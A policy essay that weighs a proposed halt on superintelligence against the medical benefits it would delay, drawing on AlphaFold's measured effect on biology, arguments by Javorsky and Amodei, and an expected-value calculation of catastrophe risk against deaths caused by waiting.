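Aguirre predicts that people "may lose surprisingly little" by forgoing superintelligence. Nobody can test that directly, but AlphaFold's record shows how much one excellent narrow tool has changed science and medicine so far. DeepMind released the code and the first large batch of predictions in July 2021. The five years since then are long enough for biologists to change what they study, but a medicine typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop.

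### What biologists did with the predictions

The economists Hill and Stein (2026), of Northwestern University and the University of California, Berkeley, tried to measure AlphaFold 2's effect. Their working paper, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, has not been peer reviewed.

Researchers first checked whether laboratories had stopped determining structures by experiment, since an experiment can cost $100,000 or more and a prediction is free. They counted 61,638 protein structures deposited in the Protein Data Bank between 2017 and early 2024, leaving out near-duplicates and Covid-19 proteins. The rate of deposits did not fall after AlphaFold's release in July 2021, and *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* published such structures about as often as before. Older projects cannot fully explain this, because scientists collected the data for over 60 percent of the latest structures after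 the release.

Structural biologists may be reluctant to give up work they trained for, as Hill and Stein acknowledge. But experiments still supply details that predictions get wrong, and AlphaFold has made many experiments easier. To interpret X-ray data from a crystal, researchers usually start from the known structure of a similar protein, a technique called molecular replacement. Before AlphaFold, they used it for just under half of the proteins that resembled nothing in the archive, and afterwards that share rose by 21 percentage points. By the end of the study, when researchers used the technique on a protein without a close known relative, they started from an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

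The larger question is whether AlphaFold changed research outside structural biology. Hill and Stein studied this by following 546,646 proteins in Swiss-Prot, a database whose curators link each protein to the important papers about it. Only about 8 percent of these proteins had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. A prediction added little for those proteins, but it often gave researchers their first good look at the shape of the others. If the predictions were useful, research on the unsolved proteins should have grown faster than research on the solved ones after 2021. Research on the two groups had grown at similar rates before then, as the comparison requires.

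The comparison uses growth rates because the solved proteins already had 9 to 18 times as many papers. For example, if papers on solved proteins rose by 10 percent and papers on unsolved proteins by 34 percent, the ratio would be 1.34 divided by 1.10, or about 1.22, which is a relative increase of 22 percent. The actual estimates run from 16 to 25 percent, depending on how the economists counted papers about several proteins at once, and the effect had grown to between 35 and 40 percent by 2024. Papers on previously unsolved proteins also cited AlphaFold about 50 percent more often than papers on solved ones, which makes it less likely that something else caused the change.

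These figures are relative, so the result would also be 22 percent if research on unsolved proteins had stayed level while research on solved ones fell by 18 percent. The study is therefore better evidence that biologists turned towards neglected proteins than that they did more research overall. The estimate drops to 7 to 17 percent if a protein counts as solved whenever a moderately similar one had a known structure. Even so, a narrow tool changed the direction of a large field within three years, and people decided what to do with it.

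Hill and Stein then ran the same comparison on early drug research, using ChEMBL, a public database of experiments that test how strongly small molecules act on proteins. They found no increase for the previously unsolved proteins. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies leave much of this work unpublished, so the study could have missed a modest increase. Hill and Stein suspect that chemists need more than a protein's shape. Before a company spends money on a drug against a protein, it wants evidence from cells and animals that the protein plays a part in a disease. Biologists have been publishing more of that research on the previously unsolved proteins, especially in 2024, so drug research on them may increase later.

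### From structures to medicines

A researcher writing for Cancer Research UK (2026) reports that, in their own laboratory's analysis, the public AlphaFold 2 models doubled the number of druggable proteins available for drug discovery. A druggable protein is one that a medicine could plausibly act on. But companies had left many such proteins alone long before AlphaFold, and missing structures were probably only one of the reasons. Hill and Stein cite an estimate that as many as 4,500 proteins could be drug targets, and approved drugs act on only about 15 percent of them.

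No drug discovered by AI had won approval from the US Food and Drug Administration by February 2026, according to the blogger Dubach. Isomorphic Labs, the company with the closest ties to AlphaFold, still had not begun human trials in spring 2026. Hassabis had said that its drugs would be in trials by the end of 2025, and in July 2025 its president, Colin Murdoch, told Nolan (2025) that the company was preparing for trials. In April 2026 another president, Max Jaderberg, said the company was still "gearing up to go into the clinic", according to WIRED's *AI-Designed Drugs by a DeepMind Spinoff Are Headed to Human Trials*. Dubach gives late 2026 as the company's target for choosing the first molecules to test in people.

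Isomorphic was founded in 2021, and if it starts trials in 2026 or 2027, it won't have been slow by industry standards, but it won't yet have shown that AI transforms drug development. Most of the time and most of the failures come in trials, which test whether a drug is safe and whether it works. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investor, announced in August that it was backing Isomorphic and described the company as "compressing decades of pharmaceutical research into years". Isomorphic may do that, but no patient has benefited yet.

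If one of Isomorphic Labs' drugs succeeds, AlphaFold will deserve only part of the credit. Isomorphic Labs (2026) says that its current design system predicts more accurately than AlphaFold 3 and does more than predict structures. The company also employs experienced drug developers. A success would still support the campaigners' case, because the system only designs drugs.

David Ricks, the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, called structure prediction "one maybe 1,000th of the kind of problems we face in drug discovery" (Fortune, 2026). He was speaking loosely. He also wants more models for narrow prediction problems, because biology doesn't follow the same rules as human language, and campaigners would welcome that conclusion. If he is right on both points, drug discovery alone would need something like Docker's thousand AlphaFolds.

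So far, AlphaFold has changed what biologists study much more than what doctors can prescribe. This delay is normal, because a drug that chemists started work on in 2021 would usually reach patients in the 2030s. But campaigners who promise cures from tool AI can't yet point to one that AlphaFold produced.

### Javorsky's "AI vs Cancer"

The Future of Life Institute also argues that a halt would give up little benefit for a reason that doesn't depend on how well AI tools are doing. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, Javorsky (2026) argues that superintelligence would not cure cancer quickly. Javorsky is a physician who directs the institute's Futures Program. The institute also released the essay in March 2026 as a recording called *AI vs Cancer*.

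She writes that companies promising cures assume a lack of intelligence is the main barrier to new cancer treatments. She thinks the main barriers are poor data, the complexity of biology, the time diseases take, and the way money and regulation work. Her father died of oesophageal cancer. The five-year survival rate was listed as 20 percent when he fell ill and 21.9 percent fourteen years later.

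Her most general evidence is that, by some estimates, medical knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and every 73 days by 2020, while drug approvals stayed flat. This is weak evidence because the growth of the medical literature is a poor measure of how well anyone understands a disease. She also writes in the essay's summary that cancer mortality has remained largely flat, but the age-adjusted death rate from cancer in the United States has fallen by about a third since the early 1990s. Much of that decline came from less smoking and earlier detection, so it doesn't show that intelligence was the bottleneck.

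She is more convincing on specific obstacles. Hospitals design their electronic records mainly for billing. Most treatments that cure cancer in mice fail in people. Trials for cancer or Alzheimer's disease generally have to follow patients for five or six years, she told the Center for Humane Technology, whereas people who catch Covid-19 show symptoms within 7 to 10 days. The Covid vaccines also built on a decade of earlier mRNA research. Her best example of an incentive problem is halicin, an antibiotic that researchers found with AI and validated in 2020. Patients still can't get it, she writes, because doctors have to use new antibiotics sparingly, so companies can't make money from them.

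Javorsky's use of AlphaFold centers on the missing equivalent of the Protein Data Bank. In the essay she cites AlphaFold as a success that came from focusing on one well-defined problem. In the interview she called it "a data story" as much as an AI story, because of the archive behind it. She wants governments to build a national commons of cancer data. The blog Applied Symbiotic Intelligence objects that the US National Cancer Institute already has one, and that cancer research instead lacks an equivalent of the CASP contest. A data commons and a contest would probably both help, and neither requires superintelligence.

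Her remedies include AI for specific scientific jobs, such as predicting whether a compound will be toxic. In *The Roadmap Forward*, a companion to the essay, she lists organisations that she thinks deserve support and contrasts them with the big technology companies. But the list includes Isomorphic Labs, Microsoft Research and Google DeepMind. This is consistent with wanting their narrow tools and not their general ones, though it shows how hard it is to list leading builders without including the companies she criticises.

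Javorsky also compares the National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion with the $540 billion that she says companies will spend in 2026 on building superintelligence. A halt would free some of that money, but investors who expected to make money from AI wouldn't necessarily give it to cancer research.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims made for AI, agrees with most of this. In *F Cancer*, he shares her objection to the idea that the right algorithm would solve cancer at once, and calls Amodei's predictions about doubling human lifespan deluded. His one disagreement is that she "downplays just how important getting the right algorithm is". He thinks biologists don't understand the body well enough, and that progress will take deeper forms of AI that can reason about chemistry, physics and biology. In the near term, he expects better tools for people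 to contribute more than radical discoveries by AI.

If Marcus is right that curing cancer needs AI that can reason across several sciences, then AlphaFold is a poor model for that AI, and a broad scientific system might reach tier 2 or higher in Aguirre's scheme. Marcus doesn't claim that such a system would have to be a superintelligence or act on its own.

### If intelligence is not the bottleneck

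If Javorsky is right that data, time and money hold medicine back more than intelligence does, superintelligence would help medicine less than its supporters hope. But the campaign's example of AlphaFold is then also weaker evidence that tools will deliver cures, because AlphaFold supplied intelligence, which Javorsky says was not the main thing missing. Hill and Stein's finding on early drug research fits her view.

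The two arguments can still be combined. A halt gives up the difference between what superintelligence and tools would achieve in the same period. That difference is small if tools do nearly everything, as Tegmark suggests, or if neither does very much, as Javorsky's reasoning implies for cancer in the near future. A campaigner can hold either view, or apply different views to different diseases. But it is harder to tell the public that tools will cure cancer and then reject the companies' promise because no AI can speed up biology.

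The answer also depends on which version of her claim is right. In the summary, Javorsky writes that such challenges are limited by data, regulation and incentives, "not intelligence-limited". The notes to the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, a podcast interview with her, give a milder version, in which intelligence matters less than the other obstacles. The milder version is easier to believe, because some of the obstacles are technical problems that brilliant researchers, and presumably a brilliant AI, could help solve. One is finding measurements, in blood for example, that show early whether a treatment will work, so that a trial doesn't have to wait for the disease to run its course. In *The Roadmap Forward* she calls this the most valuable technical problem in medicine. Another is building laboratory models that predict human results better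 than mice do.

She does give a minimum for how long this would take. To prove that an early measurement is reliable, researchers must follow at least one full course of the disease in people. For a disease that develops over twenty years, a superintelligence might choose the right measurement at once and still need most of those years to confirm it. It could look for a shortcut in stored samples and old records, if they exist.

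Transformer gives another reason to think AlphaFold's success will be hard to extend to disease. AI is best at problems about single molecules, and these are the furthest from what happens in a sick person. A few diseases, such as sickle cell anaemia, are caused by one faulty molecule. In most others, a protein's shape is only one part of an explanation that nobody has yet.

### The case for speed

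Dario Amodei answered much of this in advance in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which predicts a "compressed 21st century" in which AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He thought the objection that an AI can be no better than its data came from picturing AI as a way of analysing data. The AI he has in mind would do the biologists' own work. It would choose the questions, invent new ways of measuring things and design experiments for robots or people to carry out, so it could obtain the data it lacked.

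Amodei accepts that experiments take time, that some data don't exist, that living things are complicated, and that laws and institutions slow progress, so he predicts years of rapid progress rather than an overnight transformation. But he thinks a small number of discoveries drive most of the progress in biology, and that more talent would have produced many of them sooner. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR sequences for roughly 25 years before anyone used them to edit genes. He also argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs work only a little, so researchers need many patients to detect any effect. A drug that worked dramatically would need a much shorter trial.

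That last point weakens Javorsky's argument about time but doesn't defeat it. The point applies well to a treatment that shrinks tumours within weeks, but poorly to one meant to prevent dementia in healthy 50-year-olds.

AlphaFold's record also partly supports Amodei. AlphaFold can't determine a protein's role in a disease, and Hill and Stein suspect that a lack of this kind of work is holding back drug research. An AI that worked as a biologist could plan thousands of studies of these roles at once, although someone would still have to run them. The general AI systems of 2026 have begun to do the planning and computer work, while people do nearly all the laboratory work.

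Kelsey Piper's essay *The Costs of Caution* (2023) argues that if AI could do the research that human scientists do, treatments that might otherwise take generations could arrive within years, so a delay would let people die who could have been saved. Cancer alone kills almost 10 million people a year, as Tristan Harris said when he interviewed Javorsky for the Center for Humane Technology. Harris said accelerationists call the deaths caused by delay the "invisible graveyard", though he doesn't accept their conclusion. OpenAI argues for speed on similar grounds, pointing out that noncommunicable diseases, such as cancer, heart disease and diabetes, account for 74 percent of deaths worldwide.

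Companies that sell AI have an interest in this argument, but it doesn't depend on their honesty. Governments have often been too slow to make useful medicines available, and the deaths of people who were waiting count even though nobody could name them. Someone who favors speed can also accept everything Javorsky says about incentives and reply that a society with far better science would have more reason to fix those incentives.

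### The argument for waiting, in numbers

Aguirre replies that waiting postpones the benefits, while a failed rush could destroy them for good. This argument is strong only under certain assumptions, and a simple calculation shows which ones.

Suppose superintelligence would eventually save 10 million lives a year that tools would not, about as many as are lost to cancer. A ten-year halt would delay every later cure by ten years, so 100 million more people would die. That total would be the same however long the cures took to develop after superintelligence arrived.

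Now suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. If rushing carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and waiting cuts it to 5 percent, the expected death toll from rushing is 800 million. The expected toll from waiting is 500 million, with 400 million from the remaining risk and 100 million from the delay, so waiting is better by 300 million lives. If only the probabilities change, to 1 percent for rushing and half a percent for waiting, the expected toll is 80 million from rushing and 140 million from waiting, so rushing is better by 60 million.

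In general, waiting is better if

reduction in the probability of catastrophe > (years of delay × lives saved per year) ÷ 8 billion.

The table gives the reduction needed under several assumptions. It counts about 60 million deaths a year from all causes.

| Extra deaths that superintelligence would prevent | Delay | Lives lost to the delay | Reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million a year (half of cancer deaths, with tools preventing the rest) | 5 years | 25 million | 0.3 percentage points |
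| 10 million a year (all cancer deaths) | 10 years | 100 million | 1.25 points |
| 44 million a year (all noncommunicable disease) | 10 years | 440 million | 5.5 points |
| 60 million a year (every death) | 10 years | 600 million | 7.5 points |
| 60 million a year (every death) | 20 years | 1.2 billion | 15 points |

The last two rows are unrealistically generous to superintelligence, since they assume that it would abolish death as soon as it arrived. Even then, someone who thought that a ten-year halt would cut the risk from 20 percent to 10 should support it. The rows also provide a check on Aguirre's statement that "almost everyone" would still get the benefit. About 7.5 percent of people now alive would die during a ten-year wait, and about 15 percent during the twenty years that some of his allies propose, so his statement is fair for the shorter wait but somewhat exaggerated for the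 longer one.

The probability of catastrophe affects the result most, because people disagree about it so widely. At the 0.01 percent that Dean Ball suggested in his debate with Tegmark, even a halt that removed the danger completely would save an expected 800,000 lives, enough to justify delaying a cure for cancer by about a month. At 1 percent, Ball's upper limit, the justified delay would be eight years. At Tegmark's 90 percent, if losing control killed everyone, it would be more than 700 years.

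The quality of tools matters much less than the estimate of risk. If tools could prevent nine-tenths of the cancer deaths that superintelligence would prevent, the reduction in risk needed to justify a ten-year halt would fall from 1.25 points to about 0.13. That is a tenfold change, whereas Ball's and Tegmark's estimates are about 9,000 times apart. AlphaFold and its successors can therefore change the answer only for people who think a halt would reduce the risk by about a tenth of a point to a few points. Javorsky's argument also lowers the threshold, because it implies that superintelligence would add less.

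The calculation also assumes that waiting reduces the risk, which is the weakest part of the argument for a halt. A pause improves safety only if people use it to learn how to control these systems, or to build institutions that can. Otherwise, the people who died in the meantime lost their chance to benefit, with no gain in safety. A halt could also raise the risk if it collapsed after years of progress in chips and algorithms, or if a country that ignored it built superintelligence first, with less care. Aguirre's case for waiting therefore depends on how good the plan for those years is, and AlphaFold has no bearing on that.

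The threshold also depends on what counts as a loss. Cancer mostly kills older people, so if a typical cancer death takes 20 years of life and a catastrophe that killed everyone would take an average of 40 from each person, counting years of life halves the reduction in risk needed. A superintelligence that greatly extended life would undo this adjustment, because a patient who died during the halt would then lose as many years as anyone else. If the catastrophe instead left most people alive but permanently powerless, someone who thought this only an eighth as bad as everyone dying would need eight times the reduction in risk. For anyone who counts future generations, extinction outweighs almost any delay, because it would prevent every life that might have followed.

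A total also doesn't show who bears the loss. Imagine a woman of seventy with a cancer that will kill her within five years, and suppose that superintelligence built now would cure her if it didn't end in catastrophe. Even with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, building it now gives her a 90 percent chance of living, and a ten-year halt gives her none. Her healthy granddaughter, who will probably outlive the halt, does better by waiting if it cuts the risk to 5 percent. The op-ed *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* argues for waiting. The grandmother could reasonably choose not to wait, but a law imposing the halt would decide for both of them.
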